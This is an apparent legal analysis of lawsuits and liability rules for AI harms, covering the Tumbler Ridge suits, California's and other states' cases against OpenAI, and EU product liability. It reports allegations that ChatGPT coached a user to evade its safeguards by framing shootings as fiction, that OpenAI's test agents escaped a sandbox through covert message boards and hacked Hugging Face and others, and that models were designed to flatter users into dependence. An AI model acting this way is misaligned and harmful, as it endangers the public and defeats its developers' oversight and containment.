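Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's automated system flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and attack planning" about eight months before the shooting. A safety team allegedly reviewed the chats and recommended telling the police. According to the complaints, OpenAI's leaders vetoed the referral in June 2025 and deactivated the account, after which she opened another. The plaintiffs attribute the decision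 to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, but OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, calls it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

Victims and their families filed seven suits in April. Thirty more claimants, including teachers and pupils who were at the school, brought the total to 37 in September, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that the province's premier, David Eby, blames those suits on OpenAI for leaving mediation. The province sued later that month.

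The claimants mainly complain that OpenAI should have warned the police and that ChatGPT itself helped the shooter. Causation works differently for each complaint. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) cites reports in Mother Jones that the chatbot told her how to get round its safeguards by presenting shootings as fiction. The chatbot also reportedly praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed and advised her on improving it.

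OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports the company's argument that it does not have the "special duty" of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens a "readily identifiable person". This argument is strong if the flagged chats named no target, since even a therapist might then have had no duty. A duty to report every violent conversation would also expose novelists and distressed teenagers to police visits. The claimants can defend a much narrower duty, which would arise only once a company's reviewers had read the chats and concluded that the police should know. They can also rely on Weirum and argue that OpenAI helped create the danger. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has written that he is "deeply sorry" the company did not alert the police, but his apology does not establish that it had a legal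 duty to do so.

Even if there was a duty, the claimants must still show that a warning would probably have prevented the shooting. That depends on whether the Canadian police would have visited the shooter, found grounds to act and kept her away from guns for eight months. In MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), OpenAI says that much of this evidence is in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel witnesses to testify, and it wants the cases moved there. The choice of court also affects how much the claimants could recover, because Canada's Supreme Court has capped damages for pain and suffering since 1978.

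OpenAI says the claimants who allege that ChatGPT helped her have quoted the chats selectively. Bot Mutiny reports that, by OpenAI's count, the chatbot refused over 1,800 of her requests and suggested over 500 times that she seek professional help. These figures help OpenAI to argue that its safeguards worked, but each refusal also shows that its system had detected a problem.

OpenAI adds that she disliked its autumn 2025 updates, wrote that she would use another AI model, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90 percent. Under the substitution argument, ChatGPT's answers may have made no difference if another chatbot would have given her the same help. However, this does not answer the complaint about the police, because switching chatbots would not have undone a warning they had already received.

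A less redacted version of the motion to dismiss became public on 7 December 2026, several weeks after OpenAI filed the motion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The federal judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, has not yet decided whether the cases belong in California or whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). A developer therefore cannot defend itself by blaming an agent for doing something that nobody told it to do.

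Legislators acted before the argument had worked for anyone. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) gives no example of a defendant winning with it and mentions one that lost, Air Canada. Its chatbot had wrongly promised a passenger a discount on a flight to his grandmother's funeral, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". A British Columbia tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay him about C$812.

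The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, fearing that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved, including evidence that somebody else was at fault. The final text addresses much of this concern by still allowing defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

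The developer in the running example could still argue that the criminal would have used another model or that the start-up was to blame. The victims would still have to prove negligence or a defect, and AB 316 does not make more of their losses recoverable. AB 316 matters most when an agent causes harm without any criminal's instructions. The developer could not argue that the agent was responsible instead of the company, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Jurors may find these arguments hard to tell apart, and judges will have to decide how much of the argument about foreseeability to allow.

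### Logs, unexplained behaviour and modified models

The record of a user's conversation with a model is usually the best evidence of what the model contributed. OpenAI tried to keep the quoted Tumbler Ridge chats out of public view, citing the police investigation, Canadian privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, a US statute that restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. On 3 December Corley rejected all three reasons and allowed only narrow redactions, such as removing instructions for making weapons. She noted that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy.

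The judge's order concerns public access to the chats, not the claimants' access. Her finding that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT could still matter in later cases. If the act did apply, a developer might refuse to give victims a criminal's conversations unless he consented.

Records of an agent's work are likely to be more scattered. The developer may have the prompts and the model's responses, the start-up a list of the agent's actions, and the hospitals whatever survives on their damaged networks. Some business customers also have contracts under which the developer keeps no logs. If a company deliberately destroys records that it should have kept for a lawsuit, a federal judge can tell jurors to presume that the contents were unfavourable to it, but a company that never kept such records runs less risk.

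Complete logs would record what the agent did but not why, and its developer may be unable to explain it. Experts can still test whether a missing safeguard would have made a difference. Suppose they give the agent the criminal's prompts 1,000 times without the safeguard, and it breaks into a test network 60 times. In another 1,000 runs with the safeguard, it breaks in 20 times. The safeguard would then have prevented two thirds of the break-ins, which is the kind of figure the victims need. But the test is possible only if the developer has kept that version of the model, and it doesn't account for how a real criminal would have changed his prompts when the first ones failed.

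Causation is even harder to prove with open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run a copy on their own computer. The developer has no logs of that use, and users can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. The developer would argue that whoever modified the model broke the chain of causation. The victims could reply that people remove safeguards so routinely that the developer should have expected it.

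Victims may not know which model the criminal used. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let a woman sue several makers of a drug her mother had taken, although she could not identify which company had made it. Each company's liability would be proportional to its market share. But those companies had all made the drug to the same formula. AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards, so market share would be a poor measure of whose model the criminal probably used.

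Open-weight models also make it harder to prove causation against developers that keep their weights private. If a criminal could have downloaded a capable model with no safeguards, his chance of success without the private model might have been 4 percent instead of 2 percent, which would defeat the claim in the earlier example.

### Lost business without physical damage

In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a steamship's propeller. The company that had chartered the ship lost the use of it for two weeks and sued. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because the dock had damaged the owner's property, not the charterer's, and did not know of the charter contract. *Robins* is the classic case on the economic loss rule, under which a negligent defendant generally need not compensate people whose only loss is financial.

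The leading California case looks more like the cyberattack. In October 2015 a gas storage facility near Los Angeles began a leak that lasted four months. About 15,000 people temporarily moved away, and local businesses lost many of their customers. The businesses that sued, including a martial arts centre and a day care, claimed no injury or property damage. A trial judge let the case go ahead, reasoning that companies that do not pay the full cost of accidents will spend too little on preventing them. An appeals court reversed that decision, and the state's Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), in an opinion by Justice Cuéllar.

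Cuéllar did not deny the trial judge's good point about incentives, but his main concern was where liability would stop. The businesses wanted to represent everyone trading within five miles of the leak, but a shop six miles away and its suppliers may have lost business too. Physical damage gives courts a workable boundary, but financial losses spread through the economy with no obvious end. Other courts have ruled similarly. Midpage's *S. Cal. Gas Co. v. Superior Court of L. A. Cnty* (2019) cites a federal ruling after a chemical spill in Louisiana and a New York ruling after a construction collapse in Manhattan.

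The rule has exceptions, but few would help the businesses in the running example:

- **Loss that follows from physical damage.** A hospital whose equipment the attack ruined can claim the income it lost as a result. The $15 billion excludes losses of this kind.
- **Other people's property.** The appeals court in the gas leak case discussed earlier claimants who had recovered lost earnings. In those cases, according to the law firm Locke Lord (2017), the accident had physically destroyed property that they needed to earn a living. A laboratory that depended on a hospital's ruined machines might try this argument.
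- **A special relationship.** In California, claimants can recover if a transaction was meant to benefit them and the defendant carried it out carelessly. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant could sue a contractor for late work on its premises, although the landlord had hired him. The developer sold model access to the start-up, not for the benefit of every shop that takes card payments.
- **Particularly foreseeable victims.** New Jersey is more generous. In *People Express Airlines v. Consolidated Rail* (1985), its Supreme Court let an airline claim for business it lost when a chemical leak forced it to leave its terminal. It limited such claims to victims whom the defendant had particular reason to expect. A hospital that had told the developer it relied on the agent might qualify, but thousands of unknown shops would not.

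Legislatures can also change the rule. Under the federal Oil Pollution Act of 1990, people can claim lost profits after an oil spill even if the oil damaged nothing they owned. The advocacy group Public Justice points out that the California court in the gas leak case suggested the state legislature might be able to improve the rule in ways that judges could not.

No such statute covers AI, so the economic loss rule probably removes three quarters of the losses from the cyberattack:

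| Loss | Amount | Recoverable in tort? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical bills, lost earnings and similar losses | $1 billion | Yes, if victims prove liability |
| Pain and grief | $1 billion | Partly or wholly |
| Physical damage to equipment | $3 billion | Yes, if victims prove liability |
| Lost business with no physical damage | $15 billion | Probably not |
| Most that victims are likely to recover | $5 billion | |

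The most likely way to increase the $5 billion is to argue that wiped or scrambled data is damaged property. Courts have disagreed about this in insurance disputes. In 2000 a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of a computer's programming as physical damage, but in 2003 a federal appeals court held that data and software were not tangible property. If a court took the Arizona view, businesses that lost data could claim the income they lost as a result, but a shop whose card terminal only stopped working for a week still could not claim its lost income.

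For similar reasons, courts limit claims for emotional harm, which could also lower the total. Cuéllar cites *Borer v. American Airlines* (1977), in which the California Supreme Court refused to let children claim for the loss of a disabled mother's companionship. Under that approach, patients could recover for their own pain, but some of their relatives would receive nothing for theirs.

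## Claims brought by states and public-interest groups

The economic loss rule bars most businesses hit by the cyberattack from suing, but it does not bar states. An attorney general can enforce consumer-protection and nuisance laws without proving that any particular person lost money. Ten states have sued OpenAI in this way since June 2026. California's suit is closest to the running example because it concerns a real attack by AI agents.

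### What a state can ask for

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because the statute covers anything "unlawful", a company that breaks a hacking law, for example, may also commit unfair competition. According to the California Attorney General's complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, the state's two main powers under the statute are to ask a court to stop the practice and to obtain "mandatory civil penalties for each act of unfair competition". A judge who finds a violation must therefore impose a penalty, but can choose the amount.

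Private claimants can do much less with the same statute. Since voters approved Proposition 64 in 2004, they have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. They can win an injunction or get back what the company took from them, but they cannot recover penalties or ordinary damages.

A state can also sue over a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as the use of a river or a highway. Unlike a private claimant, the state generally doesn't have to show a special injury, meaning one different in kind from everyone else's. It can ask the court to order the defendant to abate, or end, the nuisance. Abatement can be expensive because judges sometimes order defendants to pay to clean up a danger as well as to stop creating it.

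### How the number of violations drives the penalty

The most that California can collect in penalties under the Unfair Competition Law is

$2,500 × number of violations × number of defendants

The statute does not define a single violation, so the lawyers argue mainly about the count. California has sued two OpenAI entities over the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The maximum varies enormously with what a judge decides to count:

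| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| The whole attack | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control over agents during testing | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each hostile action in the attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each person misled about safety (invented figure) | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

California case law gives some support to the last approach. In a 1973 case about door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, the California Supreme Court counted violations of a companion statute by the number of people to whom the company made false statements. A judge can still set the penalty far below the maximum. The statute requires judges to consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful and what the defendant can afford, and the Constitution forbids excessive fines.

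In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against the company for marketing pelvic mesh implants with misleading brochures and instructions. The trial judge had set the penalty at $1,250 for each misleading communication, half the maximum.

After the $20 billion cyberattack, a judge who counted one violation for each of 50,000 affected businesses could fine the developer at most $125 million, less than 1 percent of the $15 billion in lost business. The state and the county would share the fine, and the businesses would receive none of it.

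### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and denies that it was a freak event involving "rogue" AI.

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of an experimental model. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), had already sued over the attack in September. Its complaint, which draws on reports by OpenAI and the research nonprofit METR, gives a detailed chronology. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI ran the tests without the filters that normally stop its models from pursuing risky cyber activity. The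 agents were supposed to have no internet access and could reach only an internal copy of a software tool called Artifactory. LASST then alleges the following:

- The agents turned Artifactory into a covert message board and by 26 May had used a flaw in it to reach the internet.
- On 26 June they took administrator control of the tool.
- OpenAI took the compromised tool offline on 5 July but resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents quickly built another message board.
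- On 10 and 11 July they used leaked credentials to request access to private datasets on Hugging Face. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that made its servers disclose confidential information, and gained administrator access to several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours.

California alleges that about 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). They took roughly 17,600 hostile actions over two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

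Part of the state's case is that OpenAI failed to contain its models. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed protections from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape. It also alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape and lacked the continuous monitoring called for in its own Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities. The restart of the tool on 7 July is especially damaging if OpenAI understood by then what the agents had done. If it had taken the tool offline without realising that they had reached the internet, the restart is better evidence of poor monitoring than of recklessness.

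OpenAI has told the California attorney general's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total alone is a poor guide to how serious the incidents were, since it could count both an agent that briefly contacts a forbidden website and one that breaks into a hospital. California says it cannot judge their seriousness because OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

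*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists other alleged incidents at the Wikimedia Foundation, the software repository RubyGems and DseWiki, a German site. The agents also allegedly obtained data from Australian government websites and reached employee records containing names, birth dates and addresses. They gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's passwords and keys. OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by early October, according to *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026).

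California relies on the Unfair Competition Law and the state's public nuisance statute. It wants:

- an injunction against the alleged unlawful practices
- an order to abate the nuisance
- penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant
- restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained
- disgorgement, meaning the surrender of profits from the violations

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also says OpenAI has published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general. Other developers' similar failures would not excuse OpenAI's, but if its new safeguards have reduced the danger, a judge may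 see less need to order abatement.

The deception claim looks easier to prove than the nuisance claim. California can compare what OpenAI said about its testing with what it did, whereas no court has decided whether experiments on a private company's computers can be a public nuisance. The suit had produced no ruling by early December 2026, which is unsurprising because California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they are formally served with a complaint.

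### Compensation for the organisations attacked

California is not asking the court to make OpenAI pay Hugging Face's costs. Restitution returns what a defendant took, so it suits a subscriber who paid for ChatGPT because of a false promise better than a company that paid engineers to investigate a break-in. Disgorgement would be hard to calculate because an unreleased test model earns no revenue. Any profits recovered would not automatically go to the attacked organisations, because California puts profits its attorney general recovers this way into a general fund for victims of consumer fraud.

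Hugging Face could sue on its own behalf. Xinhua reports that the company found agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models or datasets. Without ruined equipment, a negligence claim would be difficult because of the economic loss rule. Hugging Face could avoid that rule by suing under hacking statutes, since the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and California's equivalent both let a computer's owner recover the cost of investigating a break-in. But the federal statute requires intentional access and the state one requires a defendant to act knowingly, and OpenAI would say that it neither intended nor knew of the attack.

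That argument would be even stronger for the invented developer in the running example, because it sold model access to a start-up whose customer committed the crime, while OpenAI was running its own agents.

Hugging Face had not sued by October. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" for this. A platform that depends on AI developers may be reluctant to sue one of the largest, and a lawsuit could cost more than the break-in did. Smaller victims, such as the volunteers behind a wiki, have even less reason to sue. The state can sue on behalf of the public when nobody else finds it worthwhile, but the people who repaired the damage may still have to pay for the repairs themselves.

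### The other state suits

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, also sued Sam Altman and wants to hold him personally liable for "reckless and willful" conduct. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes a complaint with ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Florida alleges that ChatGPT harmed children, helped school shooters and addicted young users while OpenAI misrepresented the chatbot's safety.

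Florida seeks damages and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's maximum. According to The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman*, Uthmeier threatens penalties in the billions. A $1 billion penalty would require at least 100,000 violations, which is plausible only if the court counts each user or conversation as a separate violation.

The Hugging Face attack widened the states' concerns from chatbots to how AI is developed. On 3 August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Three weeks later, Alabama announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). On 28 September, Florida asked a court to bar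 OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight.

According to the California complaint, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models three days before Florida's request and resumed it on 1 October. Florida's motion was still pending in mid-November, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports. Pusateri said OpenAI would work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

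Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued separately on 14 October, using the same lawyers and many identical passages. Besides the main allegation that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims, Bernard and Hendrix describe three others:

- OpenAI designed models to flatter users and mimic emotion so that they would become dependent.
- It collected children's data without proper consent, which Montana says broke its privacy law.
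- Its agents committed computer crimes or acted deceptively against users' intentions. Iowa brings a separate count over how OpenAI tests them.

The eight states want penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. That order would be difficult to enforce. A judge can check whether an app verifies ages, but researchers have no agreed test for whether a model is aligned with human values. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

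The states can build on a recent success. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media. A company facing similar allegations in ten state courts has good reason to negotiate a single settlement rather than go to trial in each state.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer-protection agency, has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. It has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding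 AI safety probe* (2026).

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order a company to stop unfair or deceptive practices, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first offence unless the conduct also broke a specific rule. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court removed the agency's quickest way to win refunds for consumers. An FTC investigation could still produce evidence that helps states and private claimants, and if the agency then issues an order, the company faces a penalty for each violation of it.

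### Suits by nonprofits

LASST is not seeking damages either. It asks for an order barring OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. LASST was not hacked and lost no data, so its first problem is standing, the right to bring the case. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack.

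California law gives this argument some support. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court let a doctors' group sue an insurer because the group's staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the insurer's policy. But an organisation cannot create standing by spending money on the lawsuit itself, so LASST must show that the briefings were part of its ordinary work.

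LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law that bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. The law applies when AI has allegedly harmed "the plaintiff", and OpenAI could reply that its agents harmed Hugging Face rather than LASST. Whether the law applies may matter little, because LASST still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, and OpenAI can contest that without claiming that the agents acted autonomously. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

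Public Citizen, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and another nonprofit filed a far more ambitious suit on 12 November, asking a court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division from developing more advanced models. Claims Journal reports that the nonprofits rely on California's unfair-practice laws and accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Their evidence includes the escapes from testing environments and warnings by Dario Amodei and Elon Musk that AI could destroy civilisation.

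The nonprofits have the same standing problem as LASST, along with several other problems. California judges can decline to hear an unfair-competition case that would require them to make complex economic policy. An appeals court did so in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), which concerned how a health insurer shared financial risk with doctors. Deciding whether five of the world's largest technology companies may improve their main products is a bigger policy choice.

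The companies can also argue that California's legislature considered frontier AI and chose to require published safety frameworks rather than a halt. Under *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a court cannot use the Unfair Competition Law to forbid what the legislature has clearly permitted. The nonprofits can reasonably answer that, under the same ruling, failing to ban something is not the same as permitting it.

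Their greatest difficulty is probably the remedy. Judges normally grant an injunction against a future harm only if it is likely, and they try to fit the order to the danger. A chief executive's warning that AI might cause a catastrophe is weak evidence that one is likely. The escapes are much better evidence, but they support a narrower order, such as a ban on testing hacking agents on computers with any route to the internet. Even a complete win would not compensate any victims, though preventing an attack could save more than any later judgment would recover.

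### Public nuisance in earlier mass litigation

States have won large sums by suing whole industries, although nuisance claims have a mixed record. In the 1990s they sued tobacco companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. Under the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, the largest manufacturers promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years. Texas settled separately for about $15 billion. A federal judge had dismissed its nuisance claim, but its other claims and the risk of losing at trial were enough to make the companies pay. None of these settlements paid individual smokers directly.

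In the opioid litigation, states and local governments relied more heavily on nuisance. Three drug distributors and Johnson & Johnson agreed to pay up to $26 billion in a settlement announced in 2021, and most of it had to go towards treating and preventing addiction. Judges were often less receptive when companies refused to settle:

- In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson. It declined to extend nuisance law to the marketing and sale of a legal product, partly because the company did not control the pills after selling them.
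- In 2024 Ohio's Supreme Court held that the state's product liability statute barred such claims, which undid the legal basis of a $650 million award against three pharmacy chains.
- In 2025 a federal appeals court revived a claim by a West Virginia city and county against the distributors, rejecting a trial judge's view that nuisance could not cover the sale of opioids.

OpenAI can use the Oklahoma reasoning against Florida's nuisance claim, which concerns a product that millions of people use legally. The reasoning fits California's claim poorly, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own tests and were not products it had sold. California's case is more like one against a factory that lets chemicals escape into a river.

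California's courts are also relatively open to nuisance claims. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The companies eventually paid $305 million, mainly to remove the hazard from houses. A similar order after an AI attack could make a developer pay to secure vulnerable networks. But the court distinguished money to remove a continuing danger from damages for past injuries, so a hospital could get help securing its network and still have to sue for its losses from the attack.

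## European product liability law

In the European Union (EU), as in the United States, the maker of a defective product must compensate the people it injures even if the maker took all reasonable care. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. This includes software used through the cloud, so OpenAI could not avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a "software-based service". The directive also makes a defect easier to prove.

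### Where and when the directive applies

The directive replaces one from 1985 and covers products that reach the EU market on or after 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected a one-day error in the original text. A model on the market before that date stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. If an update substantially changes the model, however, the model counts as a new product from the date of the update.

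Member states had until 9 December to write the directive into their own law, and many started late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished by late summer. Twelve more had drafts, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament passed its act on 8 October. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill by 4 December.

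The EU's Court of Justice held in *Faccini Dori v Recreb* (1994) that a directive does not by itself give one private party a claim against another. Until Austria passes its new law, an Austrian victim would therefore have to rely on the old one, which judges must read in line with the directive as far as they can. The victim might also be able to sue Austria for the delay.

### Who can claim, and for what

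Only natural persons (human beings, not companies) have a right to compensation under the directive, but others can sometimes bring a victim's claim. For example, if a health insurer has paid a victim's hospital bills and national law transfers the victim's rights to the insurer, it can recover the money from the manufacturer.

The directive covers three kinds of damage:

- death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
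- damage to property, unless the owner uses it exclusively for work
- destruction or corruption of data that the owner does not use for work

Victims can claim for the resulting financial losses, such as lost earnings, and for pain and suffering as far as national law allows. If the attack destroys a laptop that a freelancer uses for both work and personal purposes, she can claim for the laptop and her family photographs but not for her client files. If she can restore the photographs from a free backup, she has no loss to claim for them. Pure economic loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim on their own.

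The new directive also forbids financial caps on liability. The 1985 directive let member states limit a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical products with the same defect, and Germany set its limit at €85 million. Victims with $2 billion in combined losses would have had to share at most €85 million unless they could prove fault under ordinary German tort law, which had no cap.

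### What counts as defective

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Judges consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use, cybersecurity requirements and any ability to learn after release. A developer cannot make a dangerous agent safe by warning of its dangers. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes.

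The criminal's involvement in the running example makes a defect harder to prove. A kitchen knife is not defective just because a murderer used it. The preamble also links foreseeable use to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour", though only when discussing obvious malfunctions. The victims would reply that the public expects a hacking safeguard to stop hackers, just as it expects a lock to stop burglars. This seems the better argument if the safeguard was easy to get around. If the victims prove a defect, the criminal's part in the attack does not reduce what the developer owes them.

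Chatbots raise a different problem because the directive does not treat information as a product. In *VI v Krone-Verlag* (2021), an Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a harmful answer likewise does not make a chatbot defective. But a chatbot is software that generates the answer, so a claimant could instead argue that its design is defective, for example because it fails to respond to signs of suicidal intent. Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that courts will have to work out which software errors justify compensation.

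### Evidence and presumptions

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can restrict access to trade secrets, and may require the developer to compile the evidence in a form the claimant can understand. Broad disclosure is routine in American litigation, but it is a considerable change in some European countries. Belgium's government has acknowledged that the duty goes beyond its existing rules, according to Reed Smith.

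A court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances

The second condition could cover a product that lacks legally required logging. Claimants will probably also cite breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, but judges have not yet decided which of its duties fall under this condition. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind such a defect typically causes, the court also presumes causation.

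Courts also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving it, particularly because of technical complexity, and shows that it is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The presumption has the greatest effect in countries with a demanding standard of proof. In the earlier test of a missing safeguard, the defect accounted for two thirds of the break-ins, which is enough for an American jury to find causation. A German judge normally has to be convinced that the defect caused the harm, and a one-in-three chance that it did not would leave too much doubt. With the presumption, two thirds may be enough. If the defect accounted for only one third, the claimant would probably still lose, although the directive does not define "likely". Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that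 may make the presumption easier to use. The Court of Justice may have to decide whether the directive allows this, because it generally bars member states from adopting stricter or more lenient rules.

### The model as a component

In the running example, the start-up is the manufacturer of the agent, and the developer is the manufacturer of a component, the model. Under the European Union's directive, a component's maker is liable if the component was defective and made the finished product defective. This applies only if the finished product's maker integrated the component or agreed to its integration, as the start-up did. Judge Conway let the component claim against Google proceed partly because Google had allegedly helped to build its models into Character.AI's app. The directive does not require the component's maker to help with integration, so a developer could be liable for a defective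 model even if it only sold standard access to it.

The developer has a defence if the agent's defect came from the start-up's design or instructions. If the start-up switched off a working safeguard, the developer would probably escape liability. If the safeguard never worked, both companies would be liable, and a victim could demand the full amount from the developer, which has more money. When a developer is based outside the EU, victims can also sue the importer or the developer's authorised representative in the EU, though both may have little money.

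### Updates and defences

A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It cannot use this defence for software it still controls, or when the defect is the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps control for as long as it offers the model. If users find a way to bypass the model's safeguards in March and a criminal uses the same method in June, the developer cannot defend itself by arguing that the model seemed safe when it was released. Developers have much less control over open-weight models, because they cannot update copies people have already downloaded. Anyone who substantially modifies such a copy and then supplies it commercially becomes its manufacturer.

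Developers are likely to rely most on the development-risk defence. It applies if the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the developer controlled the product could not have revealed the defect. The developer's own knowledge is irrelevant. A developer could argue, for example, that no test available at the time would have found the flaw a criminal exploited.

An English case under the 1985 directive suggests how claimants might answer the development risks defence. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions when doctors knew of the risk but could not detect the virus in a given bag of blood. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known. AI developers also know that their models can contain dangerous flaws that testing misses, and several have said so publicly. A court that followed this reasoning would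 probably reject the defence for them too. But the case concerned occasional infected bags in a mostly safe supply, whereas every copy of a model has the same flaw, so a developer could argue that the flaw itself was unknown to science.

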